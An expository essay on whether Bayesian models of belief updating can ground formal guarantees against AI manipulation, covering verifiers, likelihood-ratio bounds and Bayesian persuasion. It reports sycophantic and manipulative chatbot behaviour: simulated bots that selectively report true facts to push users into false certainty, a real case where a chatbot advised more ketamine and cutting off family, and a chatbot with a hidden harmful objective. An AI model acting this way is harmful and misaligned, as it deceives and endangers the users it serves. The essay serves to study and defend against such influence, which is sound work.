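# Bayesian models of human belief updating as a basis for guarantees against AI manipulation

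## What a guarantee against manipulation has to prove

A manipulation guarantee is a proof that an AI system's influence on people stays within stated limits. Such a proof has to assume something about how people change their minds, just as a proof that a bridge will carry a given load has to assume something about steel. The assumption about people, stated formally, is called the human model. The leading candidate is the Bayesian observer, an imagined person who revises beliefs by the rules of probability. Psychologists and economists have known for decades that real people do not revise their beliefs in quite this way. Whether that disqualifies the model depends on what the proof requires of it.

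Developers mostly check AI systems by testing many inputs, looking for bad outputs and correcting what they find. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) illustrates the weakness of this method with a hypothetical multiplication program that is just a huge table of stored answers of unknown origin. Even if the program passes 120 tests, nobody can infer that it will get the next multiplication right, because there is no simple theory of the program for the tests to confirm. The designers of a pocket calculator do have a theory of how it works, from which they can prove that it multiplies any pair of integers correctly, and their tests check that theory.

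### Specification, world model and verifier

In 2024 a group of researchers proposed to bring proofs of this kind to AI, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". In their scheme, a powerful AI system's outputs pass through a checking apparatus before they can affect the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by one of the group, describes the apparatus's three parts. The specification is a mathematical statement of the property the system must have. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, good enough to work out the consequences of any output. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

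Some proofs settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether two subsystems can ever run at the same time. Others establish a bound, such as at most a 1% chance that a component overheats while it operates. A limit on influence would most naturally be a bound, such as at most a 1% chance that a conversation shifts a user's belief by more than a set amount. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British government programme on such proofs, Ammann suggests specifications that cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing. That comparison matters here because people often change their minds for reasons unrelated to AI, and a specification should limit the difference the system makes.

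The verifier is the least difficult of the three. A proof certificate, a mathematical object showing that a system meets its specification, is often far easier to check than to find, so developers can leave the search to AI and keep the checker small. Ammann concludes that as automated proof search grows, trust will rest more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must then audit with care. In a manipulation guarantee, the human model is the assumption that most needs auditing. If it is false, the theorem may still be valid, but it does not describe real people.

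Andrew Dickson, a critic of the whole approach, similarly objects that its proofs concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that every safety method depends on assumptions that could be wrong, and that with this one its assumptions are at least written down where others can inspect them. That answer is fair as far as it goes, and it shifts the debate to how good the human model is.

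So far, people building such proofs have mostly worked on easier subjects than psychology. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, which describes the same £59 million programme, lists cybersecurity first among the programme's applications. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes world models with formal guarantees as research still to be done.

### Limits on wording and limits on effects

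A developer could try to avoid using a human model by restricting what the system may write. For example, a rule could ban certain phrases or require every answer about medicines to end with advice to see a doctor. A verifier can check such a rule from the text alone, without considering who reads it or how they interpret it.

The same words can affect people differently. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. The chatbot recommends taking a bowl, and the child puts a metal one in the microwave. The recommendation is harmless in itself, but dangerous because of what this user is likely to do next. A system can identify the need to specify a microwave-safe bowl only if it has some forecast of what the user will do.

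Bajcsy and Fisac express the example mathematically. Their model represents the state of the outside world, the AI system's internal state and the human's internal state, which includes the person's current beliefs and intentions. The next state of the world depends on the actions of both the AI system and the human. The human's internal state changes in response to the system's outputs, the person's own actions and whatever else the person observes. The rule for this change is a human model. The system can't observe the rule or the person's state directly, so it has to estimate both.

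In the microwave example, the child's belief matters because it leads to a fire, whereas a guarantee against manipulation has to limit the belief or choice itself. Definitions of manipulation differ over which changes count, but nearly all of them refer to something that happens in the person. Suppose the specification is that no conversation may raise a user's confidence in some investment from below 25% to above 50%. The world model must then include the user's confidence and a rule for how it changes. A list of forbidden phrases can't replace that rule, because a conversation could obey the list and still push the user's confidence past 50%.

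Bajcsy and Fisac allow for specifications like this one. They define failure over pairs of world states and human states, so psychological harm to a person counts as a failure even if nothing in the outside world has changed. They also admit that a chatbot may be unable to detect such harm. In practice, their system avoids the states it infers to be failures, so the guarantee applies only indirectly to the person's actual state.

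Worden reaches a similar conclusion about guardrails in general. The unforeseen consequences of AI are as much social as physical, so a world model confined to physics will miss many of them. But theories of people predict much less than theories of nature do. Worden suggests acknowledging this limit and giving the model broad probability distributions over what people might do, although the guardrail will then block more actions.

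### Bayes' rule

What the Bayesian observer supplies is the missing rule for how a belief moves. The person starts with a prior, the probability they give a claim before any new evidence. A signal then arrives, which can be any message or observation that carries evidence. Its likelihood is how probable the signal would be if a given claim were true. Dividing the likelihood under the claim by the likelihood under its rival gives the likelihood ratio, the measure of how strong the evidence is. The probability that the person ends with is the posterior. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

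posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) works through a medical example. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4, a probability of 20%. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Counting patients gives the same result. Among 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive, so 18 of the 42 patients who test positive are sick.

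The calculation is the same when the signal is a message. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a supplement works, then sees a review she considers three times as likely to appear if the supplement works as it would be if the supplement didn't, she should raise her estimate to 43%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

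With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. The reader starts at −2 bits, the review adds about 1.58, and she ends at about −0.42, which is 43% again. A second, equally strong and independent review adds another 1.58 bits and takes her to odds of 9:4, or 69%. According to *Bayes' rule*, an entry in the online mathematics reference Arbital, the main reason to work on this scale is that it gives a better grasp of how strong a piece of evidence is.

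Log odds are also useful for proofs because the distance that an ideal Bayesian (a person who always updates exactly by the rule) moves on this scale depends only on the signal, not on the prior. If a verifier could show that no message has a likelihood ratio above 3, it would have shown that no single message can raise an ideal Bayesian's log odds by more than 1.58 bits, whatever they believed beforehand. A reader at 5% could rise to about 14%, and one at 50% could rise to 75%.

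Even for ideal Bayesians, a useful limit has to cover the whole conversation, because the bits of evidence from each message add up. Ten messages that each just meet the limit have a combined likelihood ratio of up to 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049, enough to move the reader who began at 20% past 99.9%. For real people, the calculation also assumes that they update exactly as much as Bayes' rule requires and that the verifier knows what likelihood ratio the reader assigns to each message.

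### Safe models that are not exact

A human model does not have to be exact to support a proof. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* illustrates this with a model of a device's temperature. The model might specify only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without giving an exact value or a probability for each value under the limit. If the device is in danger only above 80 degrees, that bound is enough for a safety proof. Specialists call such a model a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows all behaviour that occurs and may also allow some that never does.

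The idea is standard in the analysis of computer programs. As *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* explains, testing examines only some of the ways a program might run and can miss the one that goes wrong. An over-approximation covers all of them, and possibly others that can't occur. If nothing in this larger set enters the forbidden zone, then no run of the real program does either.

A model that allows behavior the device never shows can cause false alarms, in which the analysis reports a possible violation that could never happen. Suppose the danger began at 45 degrees and the device never went above 30. The device would be safe, but a model that allows anything below 50 could not be used to prove it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts a similar drawback in a proposal for screening viruses, where a test strict enough to exclude every virus that can enter a human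 cell would also exclude some helpful gene therapies.

A false alarm makes a system less useful, but a model that leaves out something the device can do undermines the guarantee. If the device can reach 55 degrees, any proof that relied on a limit of 50 no longer holds. Engineers therefore often add a monitor that compares live readings with the model and switches to a cautious backup system when the two disagree. There is no such ready check for beliefs, because they can't be measured directly. It is disputed whether anyone can build a sound over-approximation of human psychology at all.

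### Three jobs for a Bayesian model

A Bayesian model could play any of three roles in a guarantee against manipulation. It could predict what a user will believe after reading a message, define what the user ought to believe given the evidence, or set bounds that the user's belief will stay within. An argument that the model succeeds or fails in one of these roles may not apply to the others.

An ideal Bayesian who starts at 20% and sees a review with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves to 43%. If a real reader ends at 30% instead, the model is wrong by 13 percentage points as a description. It can still be right as a norm, since one can say that she moved too little, and it holds as an upper bound, because she stayed below 43%. If another reader starts at 20%, sees the same review and jumps to 60%, the model is again wrong only as a description and not as a norm, but this time the upper bound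 fails, and so does any proof that relied on it. One such reader is enough to break the proof, because the bound has to hold for every reader and not just on average. A descriptive model can be wrong about many individuals and still be useful, as long as its errors are small or cancel out.

Recent experiments have compared how people update their beliefs about AI systems with Bayes' rule and found departures from it. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), users who received feedback on an AI system's performance revised their beliefs in the right direction but by less than the Bayesian benchmark. This average obscured the difference between whether users changed their reported beliefs at all and how far they changed them, so the analysis had to address the first question before the second. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that users carried beliefs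 about an AI system over from one task to the next, where rational agents would have started afresh. Both results are evidence against the ideal Bayesian as a description of how people update, but not as a norm for how they should. An upper bound on belief change still holds if people update too little, but a guarantee that relied on them to accept a correction in full would fail.

Bajcsy and Fisac use a bounding model of the human. They define a set of actions the person might take in a given situation and assume the person will pick the one that is worst for safety. They stress that the model is worst-case and not statistically calibrated. Designers can choose how wide this set is, from every action a human could perform to a narrower set that excludes conduct they think they may disregard, such as knowingly doing something harmful. The theorem then guarantees safety for all behaviour inside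 the set but doesn't cover behaviour outside it. The width is awkward to choose when the model describes beliefs. If the model lets any message lead to any belief, it is certainly sound, but no message would ever pass the verifier. Each narrowing makes more proofs possible but adds an assumption about people that could be false.

The main views differ on which of these purposes a Bayesian model can serve. One uses the ideal Bayesian as the standard, so a system's influence is acceptable if people end up believing what correct updating on the evidence would lead them to believe. Another keeps the form of Bayes' rule but adjusts it for known human errors, to try to describe how people actually update. A third replaces the formula with a predictor trained on data about how people respond. Sceptics hold that no model of an individual's psychology, Bayesian or learned, is reliable enough to base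 a proof on.

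## The view that an ideal Bayesian sets the standard

If the ideal Bayesian is the standard, manipulation is influence that works only because people depart from Bayes' rule. A message that moves a real person exactly as far as it would move an ideal Bayesian has persuaded by evidence. If the person moves further, something other than evidence did the rest. The view suits proofs because it turns manipulation into a quantity, a gap on the log-odds scale:

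gap = log odds the person reaches − log odds an ideal Bayesian with the same prior would reach from the same message

In the supplement example, the review warrants odds of 3:4. The reader who jumps to 60% ends at odds of 3:2, which is twice that, so her gap is one bit. The reader who stops at 30% has a gap of about −0.8 bits. Because the person and the ideal Bayesian share a prior, the gap equals the change in the person's log odds minus the log likelihood ratio. In practice, though, the person's prior is hard to find out.

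Overreacting to information is more dangerous than underreacting to it. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) considers people who always distort the Bayesian posterior in the same way after a signal. Such a person is exploitable if her expected loss can be made arbitrarily large by the choice of prior, signal and decision. The paper proves that only people who underreact to information are safe from this. A sender, the party who chooses what to communicate, can still profit from underreaction, for instance by getting a patient to dismiss a true warning, but the losses are limited.

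People also misread weather forecasts, so a departure from Bayes' rule does not by itself show manipulation. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2025) addresses a similar problem in language models by asking a model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior, then using Bayes' rule to compute what the posterior should have been. It also asks for the posterior after mentioning that a third party expects the outcome, and again after saying that the user does. If the model moves further for the user than for the third party, the paper attributes the difference to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to confirm what its user says. The models did shift towards users' opinions, which usually took models that over-updated further from Bayes' rule but could bring models that under-updated closer to it. Likewise, a manipulated person's update could match Bayes' rule because the manipulation happened to cancel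 her usual caution. It is therefore safer to compare her response with how she would respond to the same evidence presented plainly.

Atwell and colleagues use the model's own likelihoods, so they test only whether its beliefs are consistent. The same test applied to people would miss a lot of fraud. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes a swindler who poses as a police officer investigating a bank teller and asks his victim to withdraw her life savings. She may update correctly given what she believes about the man. Her beliefs would differ from the ideal Bayesian's only if the ideal Bayesian knows how often such requests come from swindlers.

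### Rival definitions

Noggle had already defined manipulation by distance from an ideal, but his ideal covers desire and emotion as well as belief. In his account, a manipulator tries to move at least one of the three away from its ideal setting. The Bayesian gap covers only belief. When Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he is hungry and could turn stones into bread, Christ learns nothing new, so there need be no gap. Threats need not create one either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists as one tactic making it clear to a friend that you will sulk or end the friendship unless she gives in. She may correctly believe this and give in without any error in updating. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* finds good initial reason to apply the word "manipulation" even to some valid arguments from true premises.

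Definitions of manipulation written for AI usually begin with the system's aims or methods. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies incentives to change people, intent, covertness and harm as four possible ingredients. It defines a system as having intent if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, and it reports no consensus on how to measure this. Harm requires a judgement about which changes in people are bad. Some researchers avoid that judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but this would include a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn. The Bayesian gap does not count the maths tutor as manipulative, and measuring it does not require inspecting the system's motives.

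The ideal Bayesian standard also handles one of the harder examples. Someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you, truthfully, about recent crashes. He would mention them whether or not your flight was dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. If you cancel because you now think the flight is unsafe, there is a gap between your belief and the ideal Bayesian's, even though everything he said was true.

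Covertness works less well as a definition of manipulation, since nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss. But it often affects how much a message is worth as evidence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. In its experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Participants who were shown the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives on screen shifted 78% less towards that objective than those who weren't. An ideal Bayesian would also discount advice on learning that the adviser had a hidden aim, so the result fits both the covertness definition and the Bayesian one. Because the disclosures covered tactics and incentives together, the experiment can't show how much of the reduction came from learning the motive.

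A third family of definitions concerns reasoning. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) counts a system as manipulative, whether or not it intends to be, when a person responds in a way that benefits the system because it has bypassed their rational deliberation, given them a faulty mental state or put them under pressure. The paper acknowledges that this may be too broad, since it could include a joke that works by briefly creating a false belief. But "bypassing" can be too narrow if read strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if it means influencing people in the way subliminal advertising is imagined to, guilt trips and flattery don't qualify, because the victim still deliberates.

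*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) uses a newer definition of manipulation, in which the manipulator deliberately circumvents or degrades someone's capacity to reason. The definition builds on El-Sayed and Brown's (2024) distinction between AI that persuades with relevant facts and sound reasoning and AI that exploits biases or misrepresents information. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how successfully it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. This is a reason not to certify a system by counting those cues. However, they measured success by the total change, which includes any legitimate persuasion. In principle, subtracting the change in an ideal Bayesian would separate legitimate persuasion from manipulation.

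### Graphic smoking warnings

Kenton and colleagues cite an argument by the bioethicist J. S. Blumenthal-Barby that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking bypass rational decision-making, although it isn't obvious that they manipulate anyone. Carroll and colleagues use the same example and note that such pictures provide no new information. The example is as much a problem for the Bayesian standard as for the others. Suppose a smoker who knows the statistics puts her own risk of serious illness at 10%. The picture would be on the packet whatever her risk, so an ideal Bayesian would stay at 10%. If she raises her estimate to 30%, her gap is nearly two bits, about twice that of the reader who overreacted to the supplement review.

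A defender of the standard could start from how far people already fall short of the ideal. Noggle specifies that manipulators try to make them fall further short. If everything the smoker has ever read supports a risk of 40%, she was underestimating it, and the picture brought her closer to the right answer. But then someone has to decide what all the evidence supports, and a sender who is sure he is right could use any trick that moves people his way.

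The picture may instead leave her estimate unchanged and make the risk more vivid when she reaches for a cigarette. In that case the gap is zero and the warning passes. An advertisement that makes her crave a cigarette without changing her beliefs would also pass.

Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition covers the warnings because, from a security standpoint, they would rather know about every such case, including the beneficial ones. Someone writing a guarantee could do the same and treat the warnings as false alarms. But an AI health adviser bound by that guarantee could not use vivid pictures that might save lives. That restriction is tolerable for a system handling investments, but harder to defend for one helping people to quit smoking.

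### No push on average

The strongest case for the Bayesian standard rests on two theorems about how little a sender can do to an ideal Bayesian. The simpler one is that her expected posterior equals her prior. Suppose a website runs a favourable review of the supplement with probability 90% if it works and 30% if it doesn't, and otherwise runs nothing. The reader knows this policy and starts at 20%. She has a 42% chance of seeing a review, which would raise her to 3/7, and a 58% chance of seeing none, which would lower her to 1/29, or about 3%. Her average posterior is

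0.42 × 3/7 + 0.58 × 1/29 = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20

which is where she started. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, gives the general proof. The probability of a message multiplied by the posterior after it is the probability that the message arrives and the claim is true. Adding these up over all possible messages gives the probability that the claim is true, which is the prior. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale. The intuition is that if she expected the website to leave her more confident, she should be more confident already.

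A messaging policy that she knows about therefore cannot shift her belief in a chosen direction on average. If the website doubled its chance of praising a useless supplement to 60%, a favourable review would raise her belief only to 27%. Little uses this to show that if a sender can say anything without penalty and wants only to increase the receiver's support, no message will persuade her. He would always send whichever message worked best, so she would learn nothing from it.

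The average here is over the reader's own uncertainty about whether the supplement works. Her expected posterior is about 15% if the supplement is useless and about 39% if it works. Any informative policy she understands likewise moves her towards the truth on average.

A sender can still change how widely an ideal Bayesian's beliefs spread around their average. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) gives an example in which a manipulator influences which signals a Bayesian is likely to recall. Her average posterior stays the same, but high values become more likely. The manipulation backfires if she recalls nothing in favour of the manipulator's preferred claim, because her confidence then falls below 50%, whereas without the manipulation it would have stayed at 50%. A sender who only needs her confidence to cross some threshold can benefit from a wider spread, so even an ideal Bayesian can be harmed.

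### The bound on false confidence

The second theorem limits how often an ideal Bayesian becomes confident of something false. If the supplement is useless, a review appears with probability 0.3 and has a likelihood ratio of 3. With probability 0.7 no review appears, and that silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. The expected ratio is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 1. The same cancellation happens under any policy. When a claim is false, each message m arrives with probability P(m | false), so the expected likelihood ratio in the claim's favour is

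Σ P(m | false) × P(m | true) / P(m | false) = Σ P(m | true) = 1

If some messages can appear only when the claim is true, the sum is below 1, which makes the protection stronger.

The ratios multiply over a conversation. Whatever the sender has said so far, the next message multiplies the running product by 1 on average, so the product is a martingale with mean 1. This holds even if the sender adapts each message to the receiver's replies.

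*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) recounts Ville's 1939 proof that a martingale like this, which starts at 1 and never goes negative, has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching k. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) treats the running product as a gambler's wealth. If a gambler starts with $1, never goes into debt, plays only fair games and stops if he reaches $99, his expected wealth can't rise above $1. His chance of reaching $99 is therefore at most 1 in 99.

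A person who starts at even odds becomes 99% sure of a claim when the product of the likelihood ratios reaches 99. If the claim is false, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1/99, or about 1%, however long the conversation lasts. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes how the same result lets experimenters check their data after every observation without exceeding their limit on false positives.

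For other starting points, the maximum chance is the prior odds divided by the odds of the confidence level in question.

| Prior in the false claim | Maximum chance of ever reaching 90% | Maximum chance of ever reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 11% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 44% | 4.0% |

People who already lean towards a falsehood get much less protection. The actual chances are usually somewhat lower than Ville's limit, because a message tends to push the product past the threshold rather than exactly onto it. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) notes that the limit is exact only when there is no such overshoot.

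The theorem also limits the danger from accumulating evidence. Ten favourable reviews in a row would convince almost any ideal Bayesian, but if the supplement is useless and the website chooses independently each time under its stated policy, such a run will appear only about six times in a million.

All of this holds only if the receiver's model of the sender is right. Suppose the reader starts at even odds and believes that the website praises useless supplements 30% of the time, when in fact it praises everything. She gives each review a likelihood ratio of 3, although the true ratio is 1. After five reviews she is 99.6% sure that the supplement works, and this happens every time rather than once in a hundred. She has followed Bayes' rule perfectly, so her gap is zero when measured with her own likelihoods, but it is almost eight bits when measured with the correct ones. Anyone relying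 on the 1% bound for a guarantee would therefore have to show that users understand how the system chooses what to tell them.

### How much ordinary persuasion is Bayesian

The standard would not be very useful if nearly all persuasion depended on errors, because a system that met it could hardly influence anyone. Little's analysis shows that much persuasion has a Bayesian explanation once he relaxes the assumptions that talk is costless and that the sender wants only support. A message can be informative because someone with good news can send it more easily, because the sender and receiver share an interest, or because the receiver can check it. Senders may also tell the truth to protect their reputations, or commit in advance to a policy that limits how often they lie.

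Some of the evidence fits these explanations. Little cites an Italian campaign that gave voters verifiable information about candidates by mail and phone, and persuaded some of them. Lobbyists spend most of their time with politicians who already agree with them, as one would expect if shared interests make talk credible. In research on AI, Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments in which the factual richness of a model's answers affected persuasion more than personalisation or model size did. Facts ought to change a Bayesian's beliefs if they are true and the sender has not selected them misleadingly.

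These findings show that people's responses are compatible with Bayes' rule, but not that people follow it. Little also identifies a pattern that the standard models can't produce. Partisan media seem to shift their audiences' beliefs on average and over long periods, whereas the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian who understood the source would not move in a predictable direction. A simple explanation is that audiences don't fully adjust for the source's bias, and Little cites direct evidence of this from heavy viewers of Fox News.

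## How an ideal Bayesian can still be misled

The main objection to the Bayesian standard is that a sender can steer or harm a person even if she updates perfectly. The gap measures only how she uses the evidence she receives, and the sender often chooses that evidence.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a judge who must convict or acquit a defendant. She knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as he can get. He chooses which forensic tests to run and which questions to ask experts, but he must report the full outcome honestly.

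If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, which is 30 guilty and 30 innocent people out of every 100 defendants. An incriminating result has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so it moves the judge from odds of 3:7 to even odds, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

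The prosecutor has not deceived her, since she knows how and why he designed the investigation and he reports the result truthfully. Her 50% estimate of guilt is correct because half of the defendants with the incriminating result are guilty. For the other 40 defendants her belief drops to 0%, so her average posterior is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, the same as her prior. Bayes' rule requires the average to equal the prior, but Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that it places no other restriction on how a sender can distribute her beliefs. The prosecutor designs the investigation so that one result raises her belief just to her threshold and the other lowers it as far as possible.

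The bound on false confidence doesn't stop the prosecutor either. If the defendant is innocent, the judge can reach even odds of guilt with a probability of at most 3/7, and the prosecutor's investigation reaches that limit. The limit falls as the judge requires more certainty. If she convicted only when she was at least 90% sure of guilt, his best investigation would win about 33 convictions per 100 defendants, and only about three of the people convicted would be innocent.

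It is less clear that the prosecutor harms the judge herself. Without an investigation she would acquit everyone and be right about 70 defendants in 100. With his investigation, she is right about the 40 she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, again 70 in total. She gains nothing from the investigation, and 30 innocent people are convicted because of it. A shopping assistant that decides which product comparisons to run could do the same to a customer who buys whenever a product is more likely than not to suit her.

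### A true fact and a worse choice

An ideal Bayesian can also choose worse for herself after learning something true. Suppose a saver expects investment A to return 1% a year and investment B to return 2%. The true figures are 0.5% for A and 0.67% for B. She is too optimistic about both but ranks them correctly, so she would choose B. An adviser then shows her B's real record. If her initial estimate carries as much weight as one year of results, four years averaging 0.67% bring her estimate of B down to

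(2 + 4 × 0.67) / 5 = 0.94%

That is below the 1% she still expects from A, so she switches to A and earns less. Her beliefs are more accurate than before, she has updated exactly as she should, and her gap is zero.

She could not have foreseen this. An ideal Bayesian always calculates that free information won't lower her expected return, since she can ignore it. But that calculation uses her prior, and her prior was wrong about A. If most savers overestimate both investments in this way, an adviser who always talks about B will regularly harm them, even if they know he always does so. If instead he brings up B only when A is worse, his choice of subject is evidence about A, and a saver who understood his policy would lower her estimate of A as well.

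### Simulated conversations with a sycophantic chatbot

Unlike the judge, who knows exactly how the prosecutor works, chatbot users seldom know how a chatbot chooses its replies, and some have come to believe extraordinary things after long conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra and colleagues used simulations to test whether sycophancy could cause such a spiral in a user who reasons perfectly.

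The simulated user wonders whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are, and starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, "safe" or "dangerous", picking each with the probability she currently gives it.
2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each one supports safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous.
3. The bot reports a fact. An impartial reply truthfully gives one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply is whichever report will most strengthen the user's belief in the opinion she has just stated, whether or not it is true.
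4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The bot gives a sycophantic reply with a fixed probability, its sycophancy rate, which Chandra and colleagues varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. At each setting they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. The bot only agrees with whatever the user has just said, so a definition of manipulation that required a plan to change her mind would not cover it.

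A user who takes the bot's reports at face value multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5 after each report of danger and divides them by 1.5 after each report of safety. She reaches 99% confidence that there is danger once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety. With an impartial bot, the chance that she ever reaches 99% is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%, even if the conversation never ends.

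Chandra and colleagues first simulated a user who assumes that every reply is impartial. When the bot could invent facts, users became certain of a false answer more often as the sycophancy rate rose, and at 100% half of them did. At that rate the replies carried no information about vaccines, and the user became sure of one answer or the other depending on the opinion she voiced first. A bot that invented facts at random, regardless of her opinion, also misled these users, but less often at every rate.

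Restricting the bot to true statements helped, but it could still choose which of its two facts to report. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a sycophantic bot can support her as long as at least one of the two facts suggests danger. The chance of that is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, compared with 40% for a single fact. She can therefore become certain of a falsehood even though everything the bot tells her is true.

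The aware user knows that the bot may be sycophantic and how it would then choose its replies, but not how often it is sycophantic. She starts out considering every sycophancy rate equally likely, and updates her beliefs about the rate and the vaccines together. Her awareness protected her considerably, but not completely. The table compares each combination with the impartial baseline, which is the result for the same user when the sycophancy rate is zero.

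| | Bot may invent facts | Bot selects true facts only |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware user | Above the baseline at every sycophancy rate from 10% up | Lower than with invention, but above the baseline even at 10% |
| Aware user | Above the baseline from 10% to 50%, then declining | Above the baseline from 20% up |

When a bot constantly invents agreeable facts, the aware user soon notices and stops listening, so her belief stays near 50%. When it invents them at a moderate rate, she still learns enough from it to keep trusting it. The truthful sycophant was more dangerous to aware users than the inventing one, and Chandra and colleagues suggest this is probably because selection is harder to detect than invention. The increases over the baseline were sometimes small, but they point out that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

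### What happens to the bound

These results do not contradict the 1-in-99 bound on false certainty for someone who starts at even odds, because the bound applies only to a receiver with the right likelihoods, a condition that Pruss (2012) states explicitly in *How likely am I to be misled?*. For such a receiver, Fowlie (2021) proves in *Derivation of Kerridge's law* that the bound holds no matter when the sender chooses to stop.

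The unaware user breaks that condition. Suppose she has just said that vaccines are dangerous, and the bot is fully sycophantic but truthful. She thinks that if vaccines are safe, a report of danger has a 40% chance of appearing. The real chance is 64%. The bound depends on the expected likelihood ratio for a false claim being 1, but with her ratios it is

0.64 × 1.5 + 0.36 × 2/3 = 1.2

Each such round therefore multiplies her odds for the falsehood by 1.2 on average. Someone who knew the bot's policy would multiply them by only 0.84/0.64, or 1.31, after a report of danger, and divide them by 2.25 after a report of safety, since a sycophantic bot reports safety only when it can't report danger. The expected multiplier is then 1 again, and the bound holds.

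Little counts a receiver as fully rational only if she both updates by Bayes' rule and understands the sender's strategy. By that stricter definition, the unaware user is not an ideal Bayesian, so the objection has to rest on the aware user.

The bound still holds for the aware user, but it limits only an average over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. Suppose she considers 11 rates, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. If vaccines are safe, her chance of becoming 99% sure that they are dangerous, averaged over those 11 rates, can't exceed 1/99. At one particular rate it could in principle be as high as 11/99, about 11%, if it were zero at all the others. The impartial bot, with a rate of 0%, can easily mislead her less often than average, so a moderately sycophantic bot can mislead her more often than an impartial one without violating the bound. A developer who relied on the bound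 would protect users only on average over the bots they thought they might be talking to. If they were all talking to the same bad bot, they could be misled more often than that average allows.

### Evidence from real users

Simulations like these show what can happen to a perfect reasoner under chosen assumptions, not how often it happens to people. Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal Bayesians as an upper limit on how well humans could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That is doubtful for users who don't know the chatbot is sycophantic, because someone who moved only half as far as Bayes' rule requires after each report would need a lead of 23 reports of danger, instead of 12, to reach 99%. The simulated user also has no other source of information. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later theoretical model, traces a false belief to the same kind of feedback loop and finds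 that strong outside evidence could free a user from it.

An experiment with people supports the claim about selective truth. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed 557 participants the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the underlying rule, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot then supplied more examples. In one condition, it chose examples that obeyed the rule and fitted the participant's current guess, such as 8-10-12 for someone who had guessed "increases by 2". After three rounds, these participants were 9.5 points more confident on a 100-point scale, but only 8.4% had found the rule. Among those who saw random sequences of even numbers, confidence fell by 56.8 points and 29.5% found the rule. A chatbot with no instructions about which examples to choose did about as badly as the one told to confirm guesses,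 with 5.9% of participants finding the rule. The puzzle was abstract and the stakes were low, so the size of the effect may not carry over to beliefs that people care about.

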